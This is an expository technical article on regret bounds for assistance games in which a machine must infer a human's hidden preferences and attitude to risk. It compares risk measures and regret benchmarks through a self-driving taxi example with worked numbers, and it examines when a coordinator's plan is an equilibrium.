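# Regret bounds for machines that assist humans whose preferences and risk attitudes are unknown

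## Assistance games, risk attitudes and regret: the basic ideas

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing exactly what she wants. Both pursue her objective, but the machine has to infer it from what she does, and in the meantime it makes choices that she would not have made. Regret measures how far those choices fall short of a stated benchmark. A regret bound is a theorem that limits how fast regret can grow.

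A self-driving taxi can take either of two roads to the airport. One always takes 30 minutes. The other takes 20 minutes nine times out of ten and 60 minutes the tenth time, for an average of 24. A passenger who cares only about the average wants the second road, while one with a flight to catch may well want the first. Capponi, Ghanadan and Stern (2017), in *Risk-Sensitive Cooperative Games for Human-Machine Systems*, built an early model around such a taxi, in which the passenger's preferences and attitude to risk are both unknown to the machine. They computed regret numerically but did not prove a bound on it. Most theorems that do bound regret address an easier problem, in which the human cares only about averages or the machine is given her risk attitude at the start.

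### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard form of the game. Inverse reinforcement learning is an older technique for inferring what reward a person is pursuing from how she acts. The cooperative version makes the observer a second player in the game.

The game has a set of world states (where the taxi is, how heavy the traffic is), a set of actions for the human, another for the machine, and a set of possible human types. Each type θ describes everything about the human that the machine does not know. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. A reward function R(s, a_H, a_M; θ) gives the value, to a human of type θ, of the human's action a_H and the machine's action a_M in state s.

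1. Chance draws a starting state and a type from a probability distribution that both players know.
2. The human sees θ. The machine does not.
3. Both see the current state, and each chooses an action.
4. Both receive the same reward, and each sees what the other did.
5. Chance draws the next state, and play returns to step 3 with θ unchanged.

The machine's strategy can depend on the whole history of states and actions, but not on θ. Later models change details that the regret bounds depend on. For example, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the human moves first, her type can change from round to round, and the machine sees the reward after it has acted.

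The idea of a helper facing a hidden goal predates 2016. *AssistanceZero* (2025) also credits Fern and colleagues, who called their version a hidden-goal decision process. Their model treats the person as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made the person a player, which gives her a reason to teach the helper her goal. Most work on solving these games has used small problems. *AssistanceZero* reports that earlier experiments had around ten or fewer possible reward parameters, while its own had roughly 10^400 possible goals.

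Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some best pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the machine's belief, meaning its current probabilities over types. The machine can therefore discard the rest of the history, and the two-player problem reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the state. That problem is still hard to solve, and the reduction assumes that the human and the machine can agree on their strategies beforehand.

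The second result is about teaching, as a small example shows. A human and a machine make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The machine's prior over θ is uniform between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, in any mix. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each item is worth only 1.00. The machine infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she had made one of each, the machine would have made 50 of each, worth 50, so she would have given up 0.02 and gained 4.1. In general, mixing brings a total of 51 and making staples brings 92(1 − θ), so mixing is better than staples when θ is above 41/92. By symmetry, it is better than making only the other item when θ is below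 51/92. A human who acts as if alone mixes only when θ is exactly 0.5, so elsewhere between these two thresholds she teaches the machine less well and ends up with a lower total.

They also ran a simulation in which a machine watched one demonstration on a grid and then acted alone. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the machine had less regret, relative to one that knew θ, after demonstrations chosen to teach than after expert demonstrations. The demonstrator was an algorithm, so the experiment shows that teaching can reduce regret but does not test whether people teach this way.

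### How the machine updates its belief

The machine starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each type of human before the machine has observed anything. After each human action, it updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each type by the probability that a human of that type would have acted this way, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

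Suppose the taxi assigns probability 1/4 to a cautious passenger, who always asks for the steady road, and 3/4 to an easy-going one, who asks for either road with equal chance. The passenger asks for the steady road. Multiplying each type's probability by the chance that it would make this request gives 1/4 × 1 = 0.25 for the cautious type and 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.375 for the easy-going type. The probability that she is cautious therefore rises from 0.25 to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.375) = 0.4, so she is still more likely to be easy-going.

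Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found the same arithmetic in a block-building task with two target shapes. One shape needs the human's next block at the side. The other allows it at the side or on top. If the machine assumes that she acts as if alone, its probability for the first shape rises from b to 2b/(1 + b) when she places a block at the side. If b is below 1/3, the new probability is still under one half, so the machine builds the other shape, and she has no move that can stop it. A human who acts to be understood would put the block on top whenever she wanted the second shape, with no loss to herself. A machine that expects this becomes certain of the first shape when it sees a side block, whatever its prior. This certainty holds in the limit of a perfectly rational human, and the machine has to be right about how she picks her actions.

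That last condition is hard to meet when the type includes both preferences and risk attitude, because either can explain the same choice. A passenger may take the more predictable road because she dislikes uncertainty or because she likes the view.

### Putting a number on risk

A risk measure represents an attitude to risk as a rule that turns an uncertain outcome into one number. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) places the average at one extreme and the worst case at the other. It points out that few passengers would accept a car that avoids crashing only on average, and that a car required never to crash could not drive at all. The measures below lie between these extremes. All outcomes here are in minutes, and fewer is better.

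**Mean-variance** scores each road by its mean plus λ times its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and lower scores are better. The uncertain road has a mean of 24 and a variance of 0.9 × (20 − 24)² + 0.1 × (60 − 24)² = 144. Its score is 25.4 when λ = 0.01, which is better than the steady road's 30, but rises to 31.2 when λ = 0.05. The passenger prefers the steady road once λ exceeds about 0.042.

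**CVaR at level α**, or conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst fraction α of cases. For α = 0.1 the uncertain road scores 60, because the worst tenth of trips all take an hour. For α = 0.2 it scores 40, because half of the trips in the worst fifth take 60 minutes and half take 20. The score is 28 at α = 0.5 and 24, the plain average, at α = 1. A passenger who judges by CVaR therefore takes the steady road whenever her α is below 0.4.

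**Exponential utility** inflates large costs before averaging them. For a cost Z and a risk-aversion parameter k > 0, it is (1/k) · log E[exp(kZ)], where E is the average. Smith and Chapman (2021), in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria*, explain that this is close to mean-variance with weight k/2 when k is small. On the uncertain road with k = 0.01, exponential utility gives 24.8 and mean-variance gives 24.7. With k = 0.1 they give 38.5 and 31.2, so the approximation no longer holds.

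Majumdar and Pavone argue that any sensible risk measure should be monotone: if one option turns out at least as well as another in every possible case, it should not count as riskier. CVaR meets this condition, but mean-variance can violate it. In the taxi example with λ = 0.5, the uncertain road scores 96, so the passenger would prefer a road that always takes 60 minutes, even though the uncertain road never takes longer than that.

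CVaR is harder to minimise than exponential utility when decisions come in sequence. Smith and Chapman note that a planner can minimise exponential utility by working backwards from the last step, using only the states of the system. For CVaR, this generally fails unless the planner also tracks the total cost so far, because that total affects whether another ten minutes of delay would push the trip into the bad tail.

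Papers differ in their sign conventions and in how they define α. When outcomes are rewards, mean-variance subtracts the variance term and CVaR averages the lowest outcomes, as in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The formula in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) divides by 1 − α instead of α, so α = 0.95 refers to the worst 5% of losses.

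### Regret and how fast it grows

Cumulative regret over T rounds is the benchmark's total reward minus the learner's. With costs, it is the learner's total cost minus the benchmark's. The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions with unknown average rewards. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) defines regret there as μ*·T − Σ μ(a_t), where μ* is the average reward of the best action and μ(a_t) is that of the action taken in round t. This total depends on chance, so most theorems bound its expected value.

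If regret grows in proportion to T, the learner loses as much per round at the end as at the beginning. If it grows more slowly than T, it is sublinear, and the average loss per round goes to zero. The speed matters a good deal, as the rates show when every constant is set to 1 and log is the natural logarithm:

| Growth rate | Regret at T = 10,000 | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| T | 10,000 | 1 |
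| T^(3/4) | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| √T | 100 | 0.01 |
| log T | 9.2 | 0.0009 |

At the T^(3/4) rate, the average loss falls to 0.01 only after 100 million rounds. Up to logarithmic factors, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved this rate for assistance games in which the human and the machine learn separately, and a √T rate for games in which the two agree on a code beforehand.

A bandit with two actions shows where such rates come from. Suppose a learner tries each action N times and then sticks with the one that looks better. Its estimates are off by about √(log T / N), so the trial phase adds at most about N to the regret and the remaining rounds add at most about T·√(log T / N). The sum is smallest when N is near T^(2/3), and regret then grows at about the same rate. A learner that alternates between the actions only until the evidence shows which is better has regret of about √T, because it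 stops testing early when one action is clearly worse.

Both of these are upper bounds, meaning that the named algorithm's regret is no larger than this in any environment that the assumptions allow. A lower bound applies to all algorithms. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reproduces the classic lower bound for bandits with A actions, which says that for any algorithm, some environment makes its expected regret at least (1/24)·√(AT). In the hard case, one action is better than the rest by about √(A/T). That difference is hard to detect within T rounds, and an algorithm that never picks the better action has a total regret of about √(AT). When an upper and a lower bound grow at the same rate, no algorithm can improve the rate.

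The log T in the table is for a fixed environment, where regret must grow at least like log T as T increases. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ren and Zhang, 2024) traces the original lower bound to Lai and Robbins in 1985. The √T bound does not conflict with this result because it lets the environment get harder as T increases.

### What a regret bound leaves out

Most bounds are stated as rates without their constants, which can be large enough to make the guarantee uninformative. The T^(3/4) bound of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also contains the number of human actions to the power 5/4, the number of machine actions to the power 3/4, and a logarithm. With ten actions on each side and a leading constant of 1, it exceeds a million at T = 10,000. Rewards in their game lie between 0 and 1, so regret over those rounds cannot exceed 10,000, and the bound is uninformative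 until T reaches roughly 10^14. They acknowledge that the dependence on the number of actions may be loose. Constants can also make a lower bound small. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, (1/24)·√(AT) is about 6.

Expected regret also averages over luck, so a bound on it doesn't rule out the rare, large losses that a risk-averse passenger cares about. For example, an expected regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds is compatible with a 1% chance of losing everything in all 10,000 rounds.

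In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue that aiming for sublinear regret means assuming that catastrophe is impossible, since a learner may make arbitrarily bad mistakes as long as its average loss tends to zero. Standard models also let the next round begin as if nothing had happened, whereas a car crash cannot be undone. The paper instead treats each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round and multiplies the payoffs. The learner can ask a mentor for help, and its total regret, not just the average, must go to zero. The paper proves that the learner can achieve this while asking less and less often if the mentor's policy is learnable and what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones. If the policy is not learnable, any algorithm either keeps asking or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe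 in the worst case.

Finally, low regret indicates good performance only if the benchmark is good. A taxi compared with a driver who always picks the slowest road can have no regret and still make every passenger late. The mentor who serves as the benchmark in Plaut and colleagues' model need not be a good one. The bounds of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the pair with about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, so the pair can satisfy them without ever earning more than that.

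## What the machine's performance is compared with

Papers on assistance use "regret" for several quantities. *Distributed No-Regret Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) points out that a better-performing benchmark gives a stronger notion of regret. The benchmarks for assistance games can differ so much that a human-machine pair with no regret against one falls short of another by a third of the available reward.

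### Three benchmarks for one game

In round t, the human has type θ_t, and she and the machine share the reward r(a_H, a_M; θ_t). The reward they actually receive is r_t.

Full-information regret is

Σ max r(a_H, a_M; θ_t) − Σ r_t,

where the maximum is over both actions, separately in each round. The benchmark is what the pair would earn if the machine always knew her type. Capponi and colleagues use it in their taxi model, where the benchmark passenger tells the car her risk parameter in the first period.

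Assistance regret, which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues introduced, is

γ · max Σ r(π_H(θ_t), π_M(π_H(θ_t)); θ_t) − Σ r_t.

Here the maximum is over pairs of fixed policies. The human's policy π_H gives an action for each type, and the machine's policy π_M gives a response to each human action. The best pair is chosen in hindsight, but the machine still observes only the human's actions. In these bounds, the approximation factor γ is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.

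Stackelberg regret belongs to games in which the machine moves first and the human then makes her best response. It is

max Σ r*(a_M; θ_t) − Σ r*(a_t; θ_t),

where r*(a_M; θ) is the reward after a human of type θ has responded as well as she can to a_M, a_t is the machine's actual move, and the maximum is over a single machine action for all rounds. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower*, use this measure for a shared reward function that never changes. It counts only what happens after the human has responded. In their driving example, a human driver swerves to avoid an aggressive self-driving car, so aggressive moves look about as good as safe ones. Her effort counts as a loss only if the reward function includes it.

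A signalling game shows how far apart the three can be. The human has one of three equally likely preferences, redrawn at random each round. Her two actions serve only as signals. The machine sees her signal and guesses her preference, and both receive 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

Two signals cannot distinguish three preferences. At best, the pair can assign a signal to each of two preferences and leave out the third, earning 2/3 per round on average. If each preference comes up in exactly a third of the rounds, a pair that always uses this code has an assistance regret of zero at γ = 1 and a full-information regret of T/3. With random draws, the assistance regret is slightly higher because the hindsight benchmark leaves out whichever preference turned out to be rarest. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected assistance regret is about 49, while the expected full-information regret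 is 3,333.

If the machine has to guess before the human signals, any fixed guess earns 1/3 per round. A machine that always makes the same guess then has no Stackelberg regret, although it is wrong two times out of three. The table gives the average reward per round for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Preference redrawn each round | Preference fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | 1 | 1 |
| Best fixed pair, γ = 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
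| Best fixed pair, γ = 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Machine moves first | 0.33 | 1 |

With a shared reward and γ = 1, the full-information benchmark is at least as high as the best fixed pair, which is at least as high as the benchmark in which the machine moves first. An upper bound on full-information regret therefore also limits assistance regret, but full-information regret can still grow linearly with T when only assistance regret is bounded.

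### Fixed and changing types

If chance draws the preference once and keeps it, the best fixed pair has the machine guess right every time, so at γ = 1 this benchmark equals the full-information one. The machine can find the right guess without the signals by trying each preference in turn and keeping the one that earns a reward. This loses one round on average and two at most, however long the game lasts. When the preference changes every round, the expected full-information regret is at least T/3 for any algorithm, because experience does not give the human a third signal.

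Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, study an intermediate case. The person has a goal, such as finding one folder on a computer, that stays fixed during an episode but can change before the next. The assistant may get better at predicting her habits, but it has to identify the goal again each time, so total regret can keep growing with the number of episodes even when the regret in each one is small.

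Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assume that the whole sequence of preferences is set before play begins. Without that assumption, an adversary could use the two players' past play to pick a preference that they would communicate correctly at most half the time. The best fixed pair in hindsight would still earn at least 2/3 per round, so assistance regret at γ = 1 would be at least T/6 in the signalling game, whatever algorithms the players used.

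The two parts of a person's type, preferences and risk attitude, may change at different speeds. A passenger may want to go somewhere different every day while her attitude to being late stays the same for years. A machine could then learn her risk attitude once and still be uncertain about her preferences on each new trip.

### When the human reacts to the machine

The standard measure in online learning is external regret, which is how much more the learner would have earned by always playing the best single action, assuming the other player's actions stayed the same. This can be misleading when the other player would have reacted to the change.

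Suppose a human and a machine receive 1 if they meet at the station, 0.5 if they meet at the café, and nothing if they miss each other. The machine always goes to the café, and the human follows it. Its external regret is zero, because with her at the café, going to the station would have earned nothing. Its Stackelberg regret is 0.5 per round, because she would have followed it to the station, where they would have earned 1. When the reward is shared and she always best-responds, external regret cannot exceed Stackelberg regret, because letting her adjust never lowers the benchmark.

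Without a shared reward, low external regret and low Stackelberg regret can be incompatible. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2019) gives an example with two spam filters and senders who alter their emails to get past whichever filter is in use. The first filter errs on 20% of emails adapted to it and 90% of those adapted to the second. The second errs on 25% of emails adapted to it and 5% of those adapted to the first. Always using the first filter gives no Stackelberg regret but an external regret of 0.15T, because the second would have done better on the same emails. Always using the second gives no external regret but a Stackelberg regret of 0.05T.

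A person may also react to the machine's past behaviour, as when a passenger stops correcting a taxi that has ignored her twice. Policy regret accounts for this by comparing the learner with a fixed action played from the start, including the reactions that action would have caused. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, construct a case in which the learner earns 1/2 for repeating the action it took in both of the last two rounds, 1 for switching after taking the same action twice, and 0 if its last two actions differed. Never switching is the best plan and has no policy regret. Its external regret over T rounds is about T/2, because switching in any round would have earned 1 instead of 1/2, and external regret leaves out the 0 that would have followed.

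Arora and colleagues also prove that this conflict disappears when both players use learning algorithms that have low external regret and change their behaviour only gradually. A human may not learn this way. Two later papers extend the measure. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) covers opponents who respond to a limited number of the learner's recent policies, and *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) allows the players' strategies to change over time.

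### Averages and worst cases over types

For any of these benchmarks, let Reg(θ) be the expected regret when the human has type θ. The average regret over the prior is Σ p(θ) Reg(θ), and the worst-case regret is max Reg(θ). Capponi and colleagues report the average. Their model also lets the machine have its own attitude to risk across types, so it could aim to serve a chosen share of people well instead of the average person.

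Average regret across types can be low even if the machine serves one type badly, just as expected regret can be low despite a rare disaster. A type with a prior probability of 1% can have a full-information regret 100 times the average.

Fern and colleagues bound both average and worst-case regret. In their model, regret is the number of times the person rejects the assistant's help, because an assistant that knew her goal would always offer something acceptable. Suppose she wants one of four folders, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A simple rule that uses these probabilities has an average regret of at most 1.75 per episode, but the bound for the two rarest folders is 3. If the assistant treats all four as equally likely, the bound is 2 for every folder. Ignoring the prior thus raises the bound on average regret but lowers the bound on worst-case regret, which is what minimax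 regret minimizes. These bounds assume that an unhelpful offer does no harm.

### Regret for a human who dislikes risk

The regret defined so far compares expected rewards. Risk-adjusted regret is V_θ(Z*) − V_θ(Z), where V_θ is the value that a human of type θ puts on an uncertain reward, Z* is the benchmark's reward and Z is the machine's. Capponi and colleagues use a version for costs that compares mean-variance scores of the total cost.

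Suppose a machine takes a fair gamble on 0 or 2 instead of a sure payment of 1. Both have a mean of 1, so the regret for a risk-neutral human is zero. Under CVaR at level 0.5, the gamble is worth the average of its worst half, which is 0, so the regret is 1. At level 0.75, the gamble is worth 2/3 and the regret is 1/3. The machine therefore needs the human's risk attitude to calculate its regret.

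A bound on either ordinary or risk-adjusted regret therefore does not limit the other. If the gamble pays 0 or 3, a machine that always takes the sure payment has an ordinary regret of 0.5 per round, but its risk-adjusted regret is zero for a human who judges each round by CVaR at level 0.5.

The risk that regret will be large, such as a small chance of losing heavily in every round, is separate from the risk in the payments. It can exist even when every option pays a sure amount, if the machine may misunderstand the human's first request and never correct itself. Conversely, a machine that always takes the fair gamble on 0 or 2 for a risk-neutral human exposes her to risky payments, but the gap in expected reward is zero every time.

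Algorithms designed for low expected regret can make this worse, because they test apparently inferior actions only as often as low expected regret requires. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (2021) traces large regret to runs in which the algorithm misidentifies the best action. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) explains that, for some families of reward distributions, the probability that regret exceeds x falls only about as fast as 1/x over a wide range, so a regret ten times as large is only about ten times less likely. The paper also shows that the class of all rewards within fixed limits lacks the property behind this rate, so the rate does not necessarily apply to assistance games with rewards between 0 and 1.

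### One round or the whole history

Regret for a risk-averse human also depends on whether she judges each round separately or all of them together. *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) replaces each action's mean with a risk measure and defines regret by the resulting gaps. With CVaR, this regret is the sum of one gap per round. The CVaR of the total over all rounds is different because good rounds can offset bad ones.

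When a machine chooses 100 independent gambles, each equally likely to pay 0 or 2, over 100 sure payments of 1, its regret depends on whether CVaR is applied to each gamble or to their total. At level 0.5, each gamble has a CVaR of 0, so the CVaRs sum to 0 and the regret is 100. The total has a mean of 100 and usually falls within about 20 of it. The worst half of its outcomes averages about 92, so the regret is only about 8. This lower regret depends on the gambles being independent. If a single coin toss settled all 100, the total would be 0 or 200, its CVaR would be 0, and both methods would give a regret of 100. Real cases often lie in between. Capponi and colleagues note that heavy traffic at one hour tends to be followed by more, so the risk of a whole journey cannot be divided up by period.

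The better action can differ between the two criteria. When the gamble pays 0 or 3, the sure payment of 1 is better in every round under CVaR at level 0.5. Over 100 independent rounds, though, the worst half of the gambler's totals averages about 138, compared with 100 for the sure payments. The gamble is better on this measure of the total from six rounds onwards.

A third approach pools the outcomes of all the rounds and averages the worst fraction of them. Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi (2018) analyse criteria of this kind in *A General Approach to Multi-Armed Bandits Under Risk Criteria*. The best plan may switch between options partway through, although they prove that for CVaR, under mild conditions, sticking with one option is nearly optimal over a long horizon. That result assumes that the options themselves do not change. *Risk averse non-stationary multi-armed bandits* (2021) points out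 that when they do change, picking the option with the best CVaR in each round may not give the best CVaR for the pooled outcomes, because an outcome that is bad for its round may not be among the worst overall.

Which criterion fits depends on whether one outcome can compensate for another. A passenger who has a flight to catch every week may care about each trip separately, since arriving early last week does not help her if she misses today's flight. Someone saving for retirement may care mainly about the total. Pooling suits the medical trial that Cassel and colleagues use as an example, where the average may favour a drug that cures most patients but kills some. In the taxi model of Capponi and colleagues, the rounds are steps of a single journey, so it makes sense for the passenger to judge the total.

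## A game in which preferences and risk attitude are both hidden

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hide only the human's preferences from the machine, and both players in their game maximize average reward. Capponi and colleagues also hide the human's attitude to risk, and they give the machine a risk attitude of its own. They apply the model to a self-driving taxi and an automated financial adviser.

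### Two kinds of risk

This game keeps the assistance game's states, actions for each player, transition rule, human types and prior over those types. It replaces rewards with costs, such as minutes of travel, and adds two risk measures.

The human's measure, ρ_θ, turns the uncertain total cost C into a single score, where lower is better. The measure depends on her type, so two passengers with the same destination can rank the same routes differently. The costs can also depend on her type, which is how the game represents her preferences.

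Once both players have settled on their strategies, each type of passenger has a score. The machine does not know the passenger's type, so it uses its measure, ρ_M, to combine the scores into one number. This might be the average over the prior, or the average over only the worst-served tenth of types.

Capponi and colleagues distinguish context-driven risk, which is uncertainty about the world, from human-driven risk, which is uncertainty about the human. If a passenger told the taxi everything about herself, the human-driven risk would disappear, but she would still face traffic, which is a context-driven risk. *Risk-Sensitive Bayesian Games for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Policy Uncertainty*, by Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, studies a similar risk among several learning agents that are each unsure how the others will adapt.

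A pair of strategies is an equilibrium when neither player can do better by changing alone:

- for every type θ, π_H minimises ρ_θ(C), given π_M;
- π_M minimises ρ_M(ρ_θ(C)) over the machine's uncertainty about θ, given π_H.

The 2016 assistance game is the special case in which costs are negative rewards and both risk measures are plain averages. Averaging each type's average cost over all types gives the overall average cost, so the machine minimises exactly what the human would minimise before learning her own type, and the two share one payoff. With other risk measures, they no longer share a payoff. The machine's objective still depends only on the human's scores, but the machine weighs the types in its own way.

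### A taxi with two routes

In one of the paper's illustrations, a taxi chooses between two routes. Suppose route A takes 30 minutes on average with a variance of 400, and route B takes 35 minutes with a variance of 100. The passenger scores a route by its mean plus λ times its variance. Her λ, which is hidden from the taxi, is either 0.01 (easy-going) or 0.05 (cautious).

| Passenger | Score of route A | Score of route B |
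|---|---|---|
| Easy-going, λ = 0.01 | 34 | 36 |
| Cautious, λ = 0.05 | 50 | 40 |

The regret figures for this example, here and below, follow from the model's definitions but are not in the paper.

Let p be the probability that the passenger is easy-going, and suppose first that she cannot communicate. If the taxi takes B, the regret is 2 for an easy-going passenger and 0 for a cautious one, so the average regret is 2p. If it takes A, the average regret is 10(1 − p). The lowest average regret the taxi can achieve is the smaller of these two, which peaks at 5/3 when p = 5/6. The peak is far from one half because taking A by mistake causes five times as much regret as taking B by mistake. The taxi should therefore take B unless it is more than five-sixths sure that the passenger is easy-going.

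Making the cautious type more extreme raises this peak only a little. If her λ is 0.1, the regret from wrongly taking A rises from 10 to 25, but the peak rises only from 1.67 to 1.85, because the taxi takes B until p reaches 25/27. Average regret never exceeds 2, however cautious she is, because the taxi can always take B.

These figures assume that the taxi averages over types. At p = 0.9 the average score is 35.6 for A and 36.4 for B, so the taxi takes A. A taxi that considers only the worst-served type compares 50 for A with 40 for B and takes B, however rare cautious passengers are. The two taxis choose differently because they have different attitudes to human-driven risk.

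Choosing a route by its worst score can help one type slightly while harming another much more. Suppose a third type hates all car journeys and scores A at 61 and B at 62. Her score is the worst on either route, so the taxi takes A, which lowers her score by 1 but raises the cautious passenger's by 10. Applying ρ_M to the types' regrets instead of their scores avoids this. The worst regret is 10 on A and 2 on B, so the taxi takes B.

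### When the passenger can correct the taxi

Now suppose the taxi has a default route, and the passenger can either stay silent or name a route. Naming one lowers her score by q, and the taxi always obeys. If q is below 2, anyone who dislikes the default does better by speaking up. With A as the default, cautious passengers speak up and the average regret is q(1 − p). With B as the default, easy-going passengers speak up and the average regret is qp. The better default therefore reduces average regret to q times the smaller of p and 1 − p.

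The possibility of correction also changes which default is better. A taxi that expects no correction should take B whenever p is below 5/6, but one that expects correction should switch to A once p exceeds 1/2. With correction, either mistake adds q to the regret, so only the probability of a mistake matters. For p = 0.7 and q = 1, the average regret is 1.4 without communication. With communication, it is 0.7 if the default is B and 0.3 if the default is A.

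The taxi has to treat the passenger's silence as evidence to get the 0.3. If it ignored her silence, it would still believe with probability 0.7 that she is easy-going. The average scores would then be 38.8 for A and 37.2 for B, and it would take B. If it expects every cautious passenger to speak up, it can infer from her silence that she is easy-going, and A is the right choice.

This makes the taxi depend on passengers objecting when they should. If a fraction f of those who would gain from objecting don't, perhaps because they are asleep, then at p = 0.7 and q = 1 the average regret is 0.3(1 + 9f) with A as the default and 0.7(1 + f) with B. B is the better default again when f is above 0.2.

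A higher penalty for speaking, q, also changes the threshold. When q is between 2 and 10, only cautious passengers speak, and A is the better default if p exceeds q/(q + 2), which is about 0.71 for q = 5. When q is above 10, nobody speaks, and the threshold returns to 5/6.

### One planner for two players

To find a good pair of strategies, Capponi and colleagues imagine a coordinator that knows what both players know, such as the current state and their past actions, but not the human's type. At each step, the coordinator gives the machine an action and the human a rule that lists what each type should do. Choosing these instructions is a planning problem for a single decision-maker.

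*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) introduces the method and shows how much searching it can save. In one example, two controllers each see one shared binary signal and one private one, and each picks one of two actions. Each controller has 16 possible strategies, so there are 256 pairs to compare. A coordinator that sees the shared signal can consider its two values separately. For each value there are 16 pairs of rules for acting on the private signals, so the coordinator has only 32 pairs to compare.

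Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the method to the risk-neutral game. The type is the human's only private information, so the planner's problem has one hidden state for each combination of world state and type. In a general two-player problem, the planner would also need to consider each player's private history. However, Nayyar and colleagues prove their reduction for the expected sum of costs over time, which a risk-averse human may not be minimising.

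In the taxi example, the coordinator picks a default route and tells each type whether to stay silent or name a route. With q = 1, there are four plans in which nobody names the route that is worse for her or names the default route, which she would get anyway by staying silent.

| Default | Who speaks up | Easy-going score | Cautious score | Average at p = 0.7 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
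| A | Nobody | 34 | 50 | 38.8 | 50 |
| A | Cautious | 34 | 41 | 36.1 | 41 |
| B | Nobody | 36 | 40 | 37.2 | 40 |
| B | Easy-going | 35 | 40 | 36.5 | 40 |

A coordinator that averages over types picks the second plan. This plan is an equilibrium because the cautious passenger would score 50 if she stayed silent, the easy-going passenger already gets her best outcome, and A is the taxi's best choice when the passenger is silent.

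### Is the coordinator's solution always an equilibrium?

Capponi and colleagues prove that a solution of the coordinator's problem is an equilibrium. If some type could lower her score by acting differently while the machine's strategy stayed the same, the coordinator could have told her to do so. Because ρ_M is monotone and the other types' scores would not change, its value would fall, so the original plan could not have been optimal. The machine cannot improve alone either, because it minimises the same quantity as the coordinator.

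The step about the human has a gap. Monotonicity guarantees only that the value does not rise when one type's score falls, but contradicting the plan's optimality requires the value to strictly fall.

The gap matters when the machine considers only the worst-served types. Both plans with default B have a worst score of 40, so a worst-case coordinator is indifferent between them. It may choose the plan in which nobody speaks up, which is not an equilibrium because the easy-going passenger could lower her score from 36 to 35 by asking for A. The same happens under CVaR at level 0.3 when p = 0.7, since the worst 30% of cases are then exactly the cautious passengers.

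The same problem arises in planning over time. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (Shapiro and Ugurlu, 2018) gives an example in which a planner minimises the largest possible cost. Each unit costs 1 or 4, depending on chance, and the planner buys one or two units. Buying one unit in every case is optimal, with a maximum cost of 4. Buying two units when they cost 1 each, and one unit otherwise, is wasteful but has the same maximum, so it also counts as optimal.

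Pichler, Liu and Shapiro (2018), in *Risk averse stochastic programming*, prove in general that a choice that is best in every case separately also minimises any monotone risk measure. The reverse holds if the measure is strictly monotone, meaning that it falls whenever the cost falls in some case with positive probability and rises in none. The average is strictly monotone, but the worst case and CVaR at any level below 1 are not.

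Without strictness, a weaker theorem still holds, by an argument that the paper does not give. At least one solution of the coordinator's problem is an equilibrium, provided that best responses exist. If each type in a solution switches to her best response to the machine's strategy, no type's score rises, so ρ_M stays at its minimum and the new strategies are also a solution. The machine cannot improve on them by changing its own strategy, because any improvement would beat the coordinator's optimum.

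Another remedy is to change ρ_M slightly. Shapiro and Ugurlu show that a coherent risk measure, such as CVaR, is strictly monotone exactly when it always gives every possible case some weight. A machine that minimised 90% of the CVaR plus 10% of the average would meet this condition, and the original proof would then work.

The proof also depends on what the machine does when the human deviates. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac stress that the machine's belief after an action depends on the human's whole policy, including what other types would have done. In the plan where cautious passengers speak up, the taxi takes silence as a sign of an easy-going passenger. If a cautious passenger stays silent and the taxi reacts as before, she gets A and scores 50. If the taxi recalculated its belief to fit her new behaviour, it could learn nothing from silence. At p = 0.7 it would take B, her score would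 fall from 41 to 40, and the easy-going passenger's would rise from 34 to 36. The proof assumes that one type's deviation leaves the other types' scores unchanged, so the machine's reaction to each possible history has to stay fixed while the human considers a deviation.

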